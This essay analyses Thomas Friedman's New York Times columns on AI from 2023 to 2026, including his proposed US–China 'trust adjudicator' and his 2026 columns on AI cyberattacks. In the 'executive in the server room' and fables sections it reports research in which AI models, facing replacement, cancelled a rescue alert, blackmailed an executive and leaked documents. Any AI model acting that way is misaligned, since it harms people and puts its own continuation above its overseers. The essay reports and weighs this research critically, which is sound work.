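# Thomas L. Friedman's New York Times columns on AI, from the "Promethean moment" to a US–China trust framework

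## The March 2023 column and the claim of a "Promethean moment"

Thomas L. Friedman, the foreign affairs columnist of The New York Times, has written about artificial intelligence (AI) repeatedly since March 2023. That month the American company OpenAI released GPT-4, the language model behind a new version of its chatbot ChatGPT, and Friedman declared that the world had entered a "Promethean moment", a time when new tools change so much that everything else has to change too. In Greek myth, Prometheus stole fire from the gods and gave it to humans. In later columns, many of them based on conversations with the technologist Craig Mundie, Friedman came to argue that the United States and China must govern AI together while they compete.

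Friedman grew up in a suburb of Minneapolis and joined the Times in May 1981, according to the *Thomas L. Friedman Official Biography*. He ran the paper's bureaus in Beirut and Jerusalem and has written the foreign affairs column since January 1995. He has won three Pulitzer Prizes, two for reporting from Lebanon and Israel and one for commentary after the attacks of 11 September 2001. His best-known book, *The World Is Flat* (2005), is about globalisation and has sold more than four million copies. He backed the invasion of Iraq and says he has "nothing but regrets" about it. The book most relevant to his writing on AI is *Thank You for Being Late* (2016), in which he argued that markets, climate change and computing were speeding up together, and that politics, ethics and communities needed rethinking as a result.

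Mundie spent 22 years at Microsoft, where he was chief research and strategy officer, and still advises the company, according to Planet Word's *Craig Mundie*, a profile by the Washington language museum on whose board he sits. He served on technology councils under Presidents Clinton, Bush and Obama. He wrote *Genesis* (2024), a book on AI and the human future, with the former secretary of state Henry Kissinger and the former Google chief Eric Schmidt. He also co-chairs a "Track II" dialogue on AI with China, in which private experts rather than officials hold the talks. Hachette Book Group's *Craig Mundie* describes him as an investor in or adviser to young AI companies, and an undated speaker page, COSM's *Craig Mundie*, lists OpenAI among the organisations he advises.

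### From a museum poem to a new era

The New York Times published the first column, *Our New Promethean Moment*, on 21 March 2023. Other papers reprinted it under their own headlines, including *I just saw AI magic, and it's the future* in the Star Tribune of Minnesota and *Everything, everywhere is going to change all at once* in The Irish Times.

Friedman begins with a demonstration of GPT-4 by Mundie, who had early access as a tester. Mundie was preparing to brief the board of Planet Word, a museum founded by Friedman's wife Ann, on how chatbots would affect words and language. He asked GPT-4 to summarise the museum and its mission in 400 words, then in 200. He asked for the same in Arabic, then in Mandarin, then in English again as a Shakespearean sonnet. Finally, he asked for an abecedarian verse, in which the first line begins with A, the second with B and so on to Z. Each answer took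 seconds, and Friedman writes that he could barely sleep that night.

This is thin evidence for a turning point in history. All six tasks rework a short description of one museum, and Friedman does not report that anyone checked the Arabic or the Mandarin. A better test became public the same day. *On overexcitable children*, by the computer scientist Aaronson, reported that the economist Bryan Caplan had given ChatGPT a D on his midterm exam and bet that no AI would earn A's on his exams before 2029. Three months later GPT-4 earned an A on the same exam, and Caplan admitted that he had been wrong. So Friedman had good reason to be impressed, although the poem was weak evidence. Skepticism was also a respectable opinion. Two weeks earlier the Times had printed *The False Promise of ChatGPT* (2023), by the linguists Chomsky and Roberts and Watumull, a director of artificial intelligence at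 a science and technology company.

After the poem, Friedman lists the Promethean eras of the last 600 years: the printing press, the scientific revolution, the agricultural and industrial revolutions combined, nuclear power, personal computing with the internet, and the present era. In such an era, he writes, "you can't just change one thing, you have to change everything", by which he means how people create, compete, work, learn and govern, and also how they cheat, commit crimes and fight wars. The printing press was a single invention, but he thinks a "technology super-cycle" drives the present era and sets it apart from the earlier ones. In this loop, machines sense, digitise, process, learn, share and act, and AI improves every step. He says manufacturers are putting it into cars, fridges, phones and fighter jets.

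Friedman's main example of the loop is AlphaFold, a system from Google's AI lab DeepMind that predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Decades of experiments had revealed about 194,000 structures; in 2022 the AlphaFold database grew to more than 200 million predicted ones. Friedman calls AlphaFold a "meta technology", a borrowed term for a technology that speeds up discovery in nearly every field, and says without argument that ChatGPT is another. The linguist Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, objects to putting protein prediction, chess programs and text generators under one name, because it suggests that a single technology can do all of them. Her objection has some force here, because AlphaFold's results did not show that ChatGPT could speed up scientific discovery, and in March 2023 the case for that still had to be made.

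Friedman ends the column by discussing how to control AI. He calls it "dual use" because, like nuclear energy before it, it can be a tool or a weapon. He notes that governments developed nuclear energy and together built controls that worked "not perfectly but not bad", whereas private companies are developing AI for profit. He concludes that no single player can manage this, so the world needs "complex adaptive coalitions" in which business, government, social entrepreneurs, educators, competing superpowers and moral philosophers work out together how to get the best from AI and cushion the worst.

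### What a complex adaptive coalition would do

Friedman describes the coalition's duties in one sentence in 2023 and doesn't explain how it would work. *Where American Politics Can Still Work* (2018) gives more detail, using the same term for civic groups that rebuild struggling towns. His model was Lancaster, Pennsylvania, where local leaders set up a foundation called Hourglass in 1997 as the county's main industrial employer declined. Seven volunteers, none of them in city government, met every Friday around a kitchen table. They researched a problem such as polluted water, made a recommendation to the city or the county, and helped find the money. From 2005 they also ran a monthly forum, closed to the press, where people who ran key parts of the city met each other for the first time. The local university and hospital each put in $250,000 a year for three years to improve the neighbourhood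 between them. A Democratic mayor and a Republican state senator worked out how to pay off the bonds for a convention centre that had been stalled for years.

All this depended on the members' trust in each other. Friedman told the consultant Martin Reeves at Davos in 2020 that the one rule of such coalitions is to set party politics aside and ask only what works, as Reeves records in *From Binary to Quantum—in Politics*.

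A larger version of the Lancaster coalition for AI would presumably bring developers, officials, teachers and ethicists together in private to agree on a goal and some benchmarks, then pass recommendations to somebody with the power to act. Lancaster had a city council and a county government to receive them. No global equivalent exists for AI, and Friedman does not say who would convene the coalition, what it could forbid, or what would happen if a company or a superpower walked out. Its members would also have less in common than the Lancaster group, who all wanted their town to survive, because OpenAI and Google want to beat each other, as do Washington and Beijing.

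Friedman's own theory makes the difficulty worse. He told Reeves that small towns adapt first because they have no "oil", his word for any resource that lets its owner put off change. Large AI companies and great powers have more of it than anyone, so by his theory they should be the last to join.

### How China moved to the centre

Friedman included "competing superpowers" in his proposed coalition from the start, but he did little with the idea for more than a year and a half. His May 2023 column, *We Are Opening the Lids on Two Giant Pandora's Boxes*, identifies the boxes as AI and climate change and does not mention the coalition. His expert for this column was James Manyika, Google's head of technology and society, who had called Friedman a "brilliant friend" in *A conversation with Thomas Friedman about AI* (2022). Manyika worried that AI might not share humanity's goals, that people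 would misuse it, and that engineers were building systems whose workings they did not fully understand.

The useful part of the column is a list of trade-offs. People who mainly fear that China will beat America in AI want to speed up American work. Those who want AI in everybody's hands may want to publish the code, which would then reach terrorists too. Those who worry about discrimination and privacy want regulation now, and those who fear a superintelligence with its own aims want to stop immediately. Friedman recognizes that these policies conflict but does not choose among them. He turns instead to ethics, arguing that the golden rule has to "scale" as human powers become more godlike. The column discusses China only as America's rival in the AI race.

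In October 2024, a week before the election, Friedman endorsed Kamala Harris in *A Harris Presidency Is the Only Way to Stay Ahead of A.I.* (2024), partly because he thought artificial general intelligence (AGI) was likely within four years and the next president would have to assemble a global coalition to govern it. He called Donald Trump "intellectually and temperamentally unsuited" to the job. He credits "tutorials" with Mundie, who told him that AI better than any human in many fields at once was conceivable in three to five years. Mundie also said that people could not supervise such machines, "because the machines will outsmart them", so developers would have to build moral rules into the machines. Friedman took from *Genesis* the idea of two alignment problems: getting AI to act on human values, and getting humans to agree on which values. He briefly mentions China, like the European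 Union, as a power that might write the rules if America does not.

After Trump won the election, Friedman visited China. In *What I Learned Most From My Trip to China*, from December 2024, he argues that only America and China together can hope to manage AI, climate change and collapsing states. He calls for a new version of the Shanghai Communiqué, the 1972 document that set the terms for restoring relations between the two countries. The two governments would agree on AI rules for themselves "that the rest of the world must follow", and would embed algorithms in every AI system to prevent bad actors from using it for destruction and to prevent it from turning on its makers. Friedman recommends that Trump try this opening to Beijing, although he had called him unfit for this kind of diplomacy two months earlier.

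China becomes central here, and the coalition changes character. In 2018 it grew from the bottom up, led by people without office, but in the December 2024 version two governments decide, everyone else complies, and the teachers and moral philosophers are gone. The change has some merit, since two states can at least bind the companies under them, which a breakfast club cannot. But the one precedent Friedman offers shows how slow the work is. Presidents Biden and Xi had just affirmed in Peru that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and American officials told him that those 17 words took months to negotiate. They cover one decision, on which the two sides had every reason to agree. Rules inside all AI systems would be far harder to write, let alone check. Mundie soon asked for more in public, calling in February 2025 for a treaty-like agreement among industry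 and governments on the use of AI, in Marketplace's *Reimagining the long-term alignment of human and AI advancements*. The embedded rules reappeared that September as his "trust adjudicator", a software layer that would check an AI system's every action.

### The first responses

The socialist magazine Jacobin responded to the March 2023 column with a mock tribute, *ChatGPT Will Never Replace Thomas Friedman*. Most of the jokes are about his prose, including his mixed metaphors, his habit of opening with a conversation, and his comparison of AI to the tornado that carries Dorothy out of Kansas in *The Wizard of Oz*. A more substantive joke describes his signature idea as the claim that "profound, revolutionary, and vaguely defined things" keep happening ever faster and that the old formulas no longer work. Vagueness is a fair criticism of the coalition Friedman called for, but it doesn't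 show that he was wrong about GPT-4.

The environmental writer Bill McKibben's response to Friedman is usually remembered for calling most commentary on chatbots "glib". McKibben gave Friedman's "tool or a weapon" as his example in *Regular Old Intelligence is Sufficient*, which he published in late March 2023, as an open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI training began to circulate. He also thought the chatbot's poetry was mediocre and guessed that its Mandarin was too, but his criticism went beyond style.

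McKibben's main question is what the hurry is. If the people building AI think it might kill everyone, he argues, then we should accept learning the shapes of proteins a generation later, even though some patients will die without a drug that could have saved them. He also argues that the climate doesn't need AI, because engineers have already made solar power, wind power and batteries cheap. Humans can decide not to build things, and McKibben thinks this may be their highest calling. This is an answer to Friedman, who sees AI as a coming tornado and thinks we can only choose how to live with it. It is also an answer to Friedman's later Pandora column, where he hopes that AI will rescue the climate through fusion and better batteries.

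McKibben's argument has the same weakness as Friedman's. A pause works only if rival companies and states all keep to it, and McKibben does not say how to get them to comply.

The metaphors may matter more than either critic allowed. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, argues that mythological language about AI distorts how people understand it and derails policy. Sinha is writing about politicians and the industry, but Friedman used similar language, invoking Prometheus, Oz, Pandora, the Red Sea and the Ten Commandments in two columns. His tornado image also fits poorly with his own observation that private companies are building AI for profit, since a tornado has no owner and nobody can choose not to release it.

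### Does everything change at once?

Friedman was making this kind of claim before GPT-4. In an undated interview with McKinsey, which Manyika conducted before he moved to Google, Friedman said that people were living in "a Gutenberg moment", with the internet, big data and AI as the new printing press, and that it was changing everything. In November 2025 he announced a new epoch, the "Polycene", Mundie's word for an age in which many forces combine at once (Bownds, 2025). The Cascade Institute's *Welcome to the Polycene* stresses how much this idea rests on climate, geopolitics and biology as well as AI. By January 2026 Friedman and Mundie were at Stanford discussing their argument that humanity had entered a new era of civilisation, the subject of *Entering a New Era of Human Civilization* (2026). The claim is hard to refute because it can be renewed every few years with a different trigger,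 and it has to be broken into parts before anyone can test it.

The part of Friedman and Mundie's claim about what AI can do has held up well. Even Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, who resist talk of sudden transformation, call advanced AI transformative in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They report rapid progress on tasks whose results are easy to verify, and they expect capabilities to keep improving quickly.

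The other part of his claim is that the change comes "all at once", and the same three researchers disagree. They hold that the pace of social change depends more on people and organisations than on the technology. A drug still has to go through years of clinical trials, however fast a computer finds it. AlphaFold's database grew from thousands of structures to millions in a year, and no hospital could change at that speed. Self-driving cars meet resistance even though, the researchers say, they are safer than human drivers, and some places ban AI from giving legal advice. These trials and bans do not depend on how good the models are. The researchers also see a widening gap between tasks with checkable answers and open-ended ones. When they had frontier AI agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. That finding could soon be out of date, and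 they plan to repeat the test as models improve.

Friedman's own list of eras supports Narayanan and Kapoor more than it supports him. Six revolutions in 600 years is about one a century, and the printing press did not remake government, work and war in the decade after Gutenberg. *AI as Normal Technology*, their longer statement, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, counts the internet, which is on Friedman's list, as a "normal" technology. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool that societies absorb, as they absorbed electricity, and not a separate species. They do not mean that it is small, and *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) explains that they do not mean mundane or predictable either.

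In *AI is not a normal technology*, the pseudonymous blogger theahura (2026) replies that the whole dispute depends on whether AI will keep gaining abilities until it can do everything humans can, including managing other AIs. If it does, slow organisations need not remain an obstacle, because AI could staff and run their replacements. The blogger suggests paying people to be recorded doing a task, then training the next model on the recordings. The argument seems right about work inside a firm. It is less convincing about bottlenecks that exist because voters, patients or courts want them, since being more capable does not by itself give an AI permission to skip a trial.

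On the evidence so far, "everything changes at once" is a poor description of 2025 and 2026, but it is better as advice. Kapoor and colleagues also say that adapting to AI will take "dramatic institutional change", which is close to Friedman's view that everything else has to change too. They would start with drug regulators and professional rules, and they want societies that can withstand AI's harms even when its makers fail to prevent them. A country can do almost all of that alone. Friedman's agreement between two superpowers is most urgent if AI advances faster than these institutions can adapt. Of the dangers he lists, it best fits the two that no country can keep out by reforming itself, a weapon in the wrong hands and a system that escapes its makers' control.

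## The September 2025 proposal for a US–China trust system

The fullest account of such an agreement is Friedman's *The One Danger That Should Unite the U.S. and China*, which the Times published on 2 September 2025. Friedman signed it alone, but he wrote that he had relied heavily on Mundie and regarded him as a partner in forming the thesis. Stanford's notice of their January 2026 talk mentions a recent op-ed by the two men, but no column under both names seems to exist. The day after the column appeared, Friedman discussed it for 25 minutes with the Opinion editor Bill Brink on a New York Times podcast episode, *Tom Friedman's A.I. Nightmare* (2025). The Times's summary of the episode says he concluded that AI could become a "nuclear bazooka" unless America and China find a way to build trust and work together.

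### From vapour to soy sauce

Friedman and Mundie divide history into three ages, by analogy with water. In the Age of Tools, before the printing press, ideas hardly moved, like molecules in ice. In the Age of Information, they flowed. In the Age of Intelligence, which began in the late 2010s, intelligence becomes a vapour that seeps into watches, toasters, cars and pacemakers, all of them connected and collecting data. They put the present temperature at 211.9 degrees Fahrenheit, a tenth of a degree below boiling, though the number doesn't measure anything. Their argument depends only on the more modest claim that a great many ordinary products will soon contain AI that sends data to a server, which is easy to believe.

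In 2023 Friedman called AI "dual use"; in September 2025 he called it the first "quadruple-use" technology. An owner can order a robot to mow a lawn or tear it up. But Friedman expects the robot will soon be able to decide for itself which to do, which makes four uses, two chosen by people and two by the machine. Laws against misuse work by deterring people, so they cover only the two uses that people choose.

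Friedman also does not think states can control AI as they controlled nuclear weapons, because private companies are building it, a reason he also gave in 2023. The two biggest nuclear powers could negotiate limits and slow the spread to other countries, but AI companies answer to shareholders, customers and sometimes open-source communities, through which anyone can get the technology. In Friedman's example, an Indian farmer who cannot read learns from a voice app when to plant and how much to water, but somebody else could use the same technology to poison every seed in the region.

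His last step concerns trade. In August 2020 Trump ordered the Chinese company ByteDance to sell the video app TikTok or face an American ban, on the grounds that the app captured vast amounts of information about its users. Friedman argues that once every product gathers data and learns from it, all of them raise the same fear, whether they run a jet engine, a power grid or an artificial hip. In March 2025 he told economists in Beijing about a nightmare set in 2030, in which America could sell China only soybeans and China could sell America only soy sauce. Mundie made the same case that June in an interview for Starling Insights' *The Starling Compendium*, a collection on governance and risk. He called it the TikTok or Huawei problem "on steroids" and said that a country whose only answer to distrust is a ban is heading toward autarky, or economic isolation.

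This is the weakest part of the argument, because there are options between trust and a ban. Trump gave ByteDance the option of selling TikTok. A hospital could insist that patients' data stay in the United States, or buy the Chinese joint with an American supplier's software. These arrangements would cost money, but they would let the two countries trade much more than soybeans. The milder worry, that technology will split into two camps, is older and more plausible. Brookings' *US-China relations in the age of artificial intelligence*, written during Trump's first term, warned of separate American and Chinese spheres and advised the two countries to cooperate where their interests overlapped while continuing to compete.

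Friedman calls this combination "co-opetition". The two countries would keep racing for the best AI while jointly building one mechanism to guard against outcomes neither wants, such as deepfake warfare, runaway misinformation and rogue autonomous systems. He accepts that neither government is eager for constraints that might slow its own industry, and he quotes Trump's promise in July 2025 that America would win the race. He also reports Mundie's impression, from talks with Chinese experts, that they worry more about AI's dangers than many Americans in industry or government do.

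### The executive in the server room

To show that a machine might choose harm by itself, Friedman quotes a Bloomberg article about tests by the AI company Anthropic. In the test scenario, an executive who is about to replace an AI model lies unconscious in a server room with lethal air. The model can cancel the rescue alert, but its instructions are to do so only for false alarms. Friedman reports that more than half of the models cancelled it.

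That matches Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment*, which charted results for ten models and found that seven cancelled the alert in more than half of their runs. But Friedman leaves out most of the context. Anthropic called the scenario "extremely contrived". The researchers had told the models to serve American interests, made the replacement a threat to that goal, and tried to leave no harmless way to prevent it. They had seen no such behaviour in real use. The phrase Friedman quotes about "strategic necessity" came from GPT-4.5, which cancelled the alert in only 7 of 100 runs. He also concludes that models are getting better at scheming, but a single round of tests cannot show a trend.

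The cognitive scientist Melanie Mitchell responded on 15 September 2025 with a post called *Magical Thinking on AI*. According to The Decoder's *Melanie Mitchell accuses NYT columnist Thomas Friedman of "magical thinking" about AI*, Mitchell holds that training data can explain both the supposed hidden agendas and Mundie's story of models that learned to translate without being programmed to, and considers both examples debunked. The point about translation is hard to dispute, since Mundie himself says that the training text included several languages. But "debunked" is too strong for the hidden agendas. In a related test, Anthropic gave the models no goal and told them that their replacement had the same priorities, and five of the 16 still blackmailed an executive in more than 60% of runs. None did when there was neither a goal conflict nor a threat of replacement. Training data may well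 explain this behavior, but a company that put such a model in charge of its alarms would have the same problem whatever the explanation.

### How the adjudicator would work

Friedman admits that building trust into AI may be impossible, then sets out three principles from Mundie. The first is that only AI can regulate AI, because human institutions are too slow; he compares them to a dog put in charge of the New York Stock Exchange. The second is a "trust adjudicator", a software layer that America, China and any willing partners would build together and install in every AI system. It would check each action beforehand, whether a person or the machine had started it. The third is that Washington and Beijing would set up three working groups like those of the American–Soviet arms talks. One would handle the technology, another would draft laws and regulations, and the third would bring in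 other countries. Anyone who wanted to trade or connect with the resulting "zone of trusted AI" would have to comply. The wider coalition from Friedman's earlier columns gets only one sentence, near the end, which mentions universities, civil society and others.

The proposal rejects nuclear arms control as a model but copies its working groups, and the two choices are compatible. Governments cannot count AI systems as they count warheads, so they would instead agree on a component and require companies to install it as a condition of access to their markets. Mundie was less committed to having governments act first than the column suggests. In *Co-Evolution with AI*, a conversation that same week with the podcaster Daniel Faggella, he discussed how governance might grow from the bottom up, through commercial pressure and cooperation between companies in different countries, with regulators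 coming later.

Joly MacFie's mailing-list post *Craig Mundie and Tom Friedman on global AI governance* gives a more exact description of the adjudicator, evidently Mundie's and apparently from the Stanford talk. The adjudicator is a wrapper around an existing AI. It receives the AI's inputs and attempted outputs, and an output goes through only if the adjudicator signs it. The rules come from a "giant curated wiki" with a page for each country. People chosen by the country write its page without negotiating with anybody, and any AI operating on the country's territory, or in its online equivalent, has to follow it.

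Where a country has no written law on a matter, the adjudicator would fall back on "doxa", a Greek word for common belief. Friedman's examples are honesty, fairness, respect for human life and the golden rule.

Friedman's example of a Chinese-made "smart hip", which learns how its wearer moves and adjusts itself, can illustrate these steps, though he does not work through them himself. Suppose an American patient starts down a staircase and the hip's software issues a command to stiffen the joint. The adjudicator finds no American law that settles the matter, so it turns to doxa, finds that the command protects the patient from a fall, and signs it, allowing the joint to stiffen. Next, the software tries to send a record of the patient's movements to the manufacturer in China. If American law forbids this, the adjudicator blocks the transfer at the first step, without turning to doxa.

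The case is harder if the software has learned that this patient exercises more after a fright, and it drafts a warning that exaggerates the danger of sitting still. If no law covers this, honesty conflicts with concern for the patient's life, and Friedman doesn't say which principle would take priority.

The example also shows two engineering problems. First, refusing an action is not always safe. A joint that waits for a signature in the middle of a step could make the patient fall down the stairs, so every device would need a safe default, which neither law nor doxa provides. Second, the adjudicator judges one action at a time, while the fear about TikTok concerned bulk data. A single reading of one patient's walk is harmless, but the danger comes from combining readings from millions of people on a distant server, and each step of that process may look harmless too.

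### Two hundred fables

Friedman's only evidence that a machine can learn doxa is a small experiment. Around March 2025, Mundie's team tried to give a language model a basic moral sense by training it on 200 fables from two countries, much as a parent might teach a young child. Friedman says he learned not to lie from the story of George Washington and the cherry tree. Mundie told him the experiment showed promise.

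Friedman does not name the countries or the model. Nor does he say how the team tested the model, or whether it did any better than one that had not been given the fables. Mundie does not seem to have published the results. The most useful finding would have been whether the model reached different verdicts depending on which country's fables it was given.

The meaning of doxa is unsettled. The Starling summary of Mundie's June interview lists three layers (positive law, natural law and doxa) and explains doxa as "cultural norms". The September proposal omits natural law. Friedman describes doxa as universal, then in the next sentence as what people share "within a community". The adjudicator can apply doxa anywhere if it is universal, but it may then contain little beyond generalities. If doxa is cultural, somebody has to write a separate version for each country.

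In Anthropic's tests, models often wrote that blackmail was unethical and then did it anyway, which also suggests that ignorance of right and wrong is not the main difficulty. When the researchers added plain instructions not to do such things, Claude Opus 4's blackmail rate fell from 96% to 37%, but its rate of leaking secrets fell only from 96% to 75%.

One of Anthropic's results does support Mundie's case for an adjudicator. In a version of the leaking test without any threat of replacement, Claude Opus 4 leaked documents in 57% of runs when its assigned goal was to serve American interests, and in 2% when its goal was to put ethical principles first. A separate adjudicator whose only job is ethics might therefore behave better than the system it checks. This is a better argument for the adjudicator than the fables, although it rests on one model in one fictional company.

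### Whose laws, and who checks the checker?

Mundie's wiki is meant to resolve conflicts between laws, and it works well for an artificial hip used only in Ohio. It works less well when an action crosses a border. American law might forbid sending the hip's data to its maker while Chinese law required the maker to collect it, and Mundie's description does not settle which country's page would prevail. If both countries had to permit every transfer, the stricter one would decide what could cross, and the result might resemble the autarky he wants to avoid.

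Surveillance is a more serious objection. An adjudicator that applied Chinese law in China would enforce Chinese censorship and surveillance in every product sold there, including American ones. Brookings was already reporting fears in Washington that Beijing would export its methods of watching citizens to other governments. Under Mundie's scheme, a government would only need to write those methods into its own rules. The design cannot ensure that AI serves only the benefit of humanity, as Friedman hopes a common architecture could. It could perhaps make foreign products obey local law, which he also asks for. That would be worth having, and it is most of what the patient in Ohio needs.

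In *Trusted AI*, the computer scientist Sandy Pentland (2026) describes a similar but narrower project. Pentland has joined faculty from Stanford, Berkeley and MIT working on what *Trusted AI* calls a recent US–China agreement to develop compatible systems for trustworthy AI agents in trade and finance. These agents carry out tasks such as purchases by themselves. Pentland thinks the technical path is reasonably clear, because traders and bankers have had centuries to agree on how things should work, but considers aligning AI across cultures much harder. This order seems right, since payments and shipping could have a shared referee long before anyone settles what doxa contains.

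Someone also has to make sure that the adjudicator is sound. In a podcast interview with Lynn Thoman, *AI Will Transform the World*, Mundie said that society cannot leave the rules to each developer. He thought that people could tune special AIs to protect human civilisation, and that AI was better suited than humans to reconciling the rules of different societies. But if people cannot follow AI well enough to supervise it, they will struggle to tell whether the adjudicator is working. Its signature would prove that it had checked an output, but the check could still have reached the wrong answer.

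Friedman's argument from speed also proves less than he claims. It rules out human approval of every action but leaves humans plenty to do. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) proposes an "adjudication layer" that continuously monitors groups of AI agents and investigates breaches under a written charter, with humans as the final authority. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) argues for independent certification because buyers cannot tell trustworthy systems from those that merely look responsible. It also recommends judging a system by its results in use, not only by a model's outputs. An inspector of the smart hip would then check whether patients fall less often and who ends up with their data, as well as whether the outputs carry signatures.

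### Verification and open models

Each government would also need to know that the other had installed the adjudicator, and Friedman does not explain how it would. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that the Cuban missile crisis led rivals to cooperate deeply and fairly quickly, but that even under such a threat states may cooperate only if they can verify each other's compliance. Brookings cites a discouraging example, the 2015 agreement between Obama and Xi that neither state would sponsor cyber-espionage for commercial gain. Within a few years there were reports that China had resumed it.

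Researchers have made some progress on the problem. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, found that many of the ideal technical methods were not yet feasible, but that greater access, such as physical inspections of data centres, could often replace them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a draft treaty under which America and China would each verify compliance independently, using satellite images, intercepted signals and other remote sensing, as earlier arms treaties allowed. The draft's wording on these methods comes from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty.

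These methods suit large data centres much better than smart hips and toasters. An inspector could test a sample of hips at the factory, but the maker could change the software in the next update, and a smart hip keeps learning. Signatures would help where one machine sends its output to another, since a bank or a power grid could reject unsigned messages, but not with a robot mower, whose output is the movement of its blade. A treaty on training the most powerful models would therefore be easier to verify than Mundie's adjudicator, although it would not address the data a hip collects.

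*The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, by the Harvard Kennedy School fellow Shlomit Wagman (2026), argues that a workable pact doesn't require trust, only shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. This differs from Friedman's view less than it seems to, because the trust he proposes also rests on a mechanism rather than goodwill. But a list of warning signs would leave far less to negotiate than a referee for every action of every device.

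Open models, which anyone can download and run, are the hardest problem for the design. Friedman's penalty for refusing the adjudicator is exclusion from trade, which gives a maker of artificial hips a strong reason to comply. But a terrorist has nothing to sell and can run a downloaded model without the wrapper. Friedman's own example of poisoned seeds involves someone misusing AI that is available "through open-source models", but he does not explain how the adjudicator would stop that person.

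The two governments could instead restrict the release of the most capable models, but China would have to want this. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Beijing was courting the rest of the world with open-source AI when the two governments held their first AI dialogue in September 2026. By then, Friedman had begun to ask for less. In May 2026 he told CNBC's Squawk Pod that he saw no reason why Soviet-style arms control could not work for America and China "on this limited domain" (*"Weapons of Mass Disruption" with NYT's Tom Friedman*, 2026). He meant AI that can find and exploit flaws in computer code.

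## The 2026 columns on AI cyberattacks and the Trump–Xi summits

Friedman's case for working with China became much narrower in 2026. In September 2025 he was confident that AI would force the two countries to cooperate more deeply than they had ever tried to, across every product that contains it. In April 2026 he and Mundie asked them only to stop the spread of AI that can break into computers. He did not mention the trust adjudicator in that column or in the one he wrote before the May summit in Beijing.

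### Mythos and Mundie's three steps

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced a new language model, Claude Mythos Preview, and said that only about 40 companies would get it. Friedman put aside the war with Iran to write about the announcement in *Anthropic's Restraint Is a Terrifying Warning Sign* (2026). Anthropic had found that a model better at writing software was also better at finding flaws in it. The company said Mythos had discovered thousands of serious vulnerabilities in a month, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic expected other models to gain the same ability soon, and thought it might spread to people with no commitment to using it safely.

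Anthropic formed a consortium, Project Glasswing, whose members include Google, Apple, Microsoft, Amazon, Cisco and JPMorganChase. They would use Anthropic's Mythos Preview model to find and patch flaws before attackers could exploit them. Anthropic did not plan to make the model generally available, although it hoped its users could eventually deploy models of this class safely and at scale.

Friedman insists that this was not a publicity stunt, and cites private talks between technology companies and the Trump administration. The list of members is better evidence because it includes Google, which makes some of the software in question and competes with Anthropic. Google could therefore check the claims and had little reason to go along with an exaggeration.

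Friedman is less careful about the consequences. He imagines a child telling her mother that she and her friends took down the power grid after school, and says he is not being hyperbolic. But after finding a flaw, an attacker still has to reach a machine that runs the faulty software and do damage there before anybody intervenes.

The security blog flyingpenguin made fun of this passage in *Existential AI Threat Friedman Warns About is Craig Mundie*. The blogger recalls the 414s, the young hackers who alarmed the American press in 1983, and describes reporting unencrypted logins on the power grid in five states by early 1999, without breaking anything. The post makes a good point that infrastructure can stay badly defended for decades if few of the people able to attack it want to. Mundie would answer that far more people will soon be able to. The blogger's examples come from a time when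 the skill was rare, so they can't show what happens once many people have it.

Mundie wants governments and companies to do three things urgently. First, they should control the release of the new models so that only the most responsible governments and companies get them. Second, they should use the delay to distribute defensive tools, so that the owners of key infrastructure can fix their flaws before hackers get similar models. Third, they should work with China and other responsible countries to build protected spaces inside all key public and private networks, into which trusted organisations can move their critical services.

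Some of these proposals depend on China much more than others. America can patch its own software alone, and a patch for a common operating system also protects the Chinese users who install it. But controlling the release of models fails without China's cooperation once Chinese companies have equally strong models. The protected spaces are the vaguest proposal and probably the most expensive. They resemble the "zone of trusted AI" from the year before, and Friedman does not say who would build them or decide whom to admit.

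Friedman also does not say who would judge which governments and companies are "responsible". On 8 April, the day after the announcement, federal judges refused to stop the Defense Department from labelling Anthropic a security risk, according to the photo caption that ran with his column in The San Juan Daily Star. The company and the administration were in a dispute over the use of AI in war. If the US government and Anthropic could not agree on whether Anthropic was trustworthy, the US and China seem unlikely to agree soon on a list of responsible governments and companies.

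### The common foe

A week before Trump met Xi in Beijing, Friedman compared the meeting with Richard Nixon's 1972 visit to Mao Zedong. Nixon and Mao had formed a tacit alliance against the Soviet Union. In *The U.S. and China Have a Common Foe* (2026), Mundie says that the two countries again have a common problem, this time a technology rather than a country. Friedman had used the same precedent in December 2024 to ask for rules inside every AI system. Now Mundie wanted the two governments to come together "if only on this narrow issue".

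His argument starts from deterrence. For years America and China have stolen information from each other and planted malicious software in each other's networks. Neither has cut off the other's power, because each knows the other could do the same. Mundie calls this mutually assured destruction, as with nuclear weapons. Such deterrence works only if the victim can identify the attacker and the attacker has something to lose. Friedman's small attackers are "two guys in a cave" with a laptop, the latest models and a satellite internet terminal. They are hard to identify and have no power grid of their own, so the threat of retaliation in kind does not deter them.

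This is the best argument in the 2026 columns, and unlike the adjudicator, it does not depend on teaching morals to a machine. Still, Friedman overstates how free small attackers are. Even attackers in a cave are in some country, whose police can arrest them and whose government other states can pressure. Friedman does not mention that America and China could therefore take ordinary steps, such as helping each other trace and prosecute attackers.

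He also overlooks one way the new attackers could divide the two powers. If anonymous attacks become common, a government can hide its own among them. An American utility that loses power may not know whether to blame a gang or the Chinese state, and officials under pressure could guess wrong.

The Nixon comparison has a more basic flaw. Nixon and Mao could oppose the Soviet Union without giving up any of their own weapons. In 2026 the danger comes from the products of American and Chinese companies, so opposing it would require both governments to restrain their own industries, even though each wants its own companies to have the best products.

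Friedman partly deals with this by bringing in the companies. He wants the "G2", America and China, to work with an "I7" of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Meta from America and Alibaba, DeepSeek and ByteDance from China. After three years, he has named some members of his complex adaptive coalition. ByteDance is a surprising choice because it owned TikTok, which he used in September 2025 as an example of a product that Washington could not trust. He does not say what the seven companies should agree to or what would happen if one refused.

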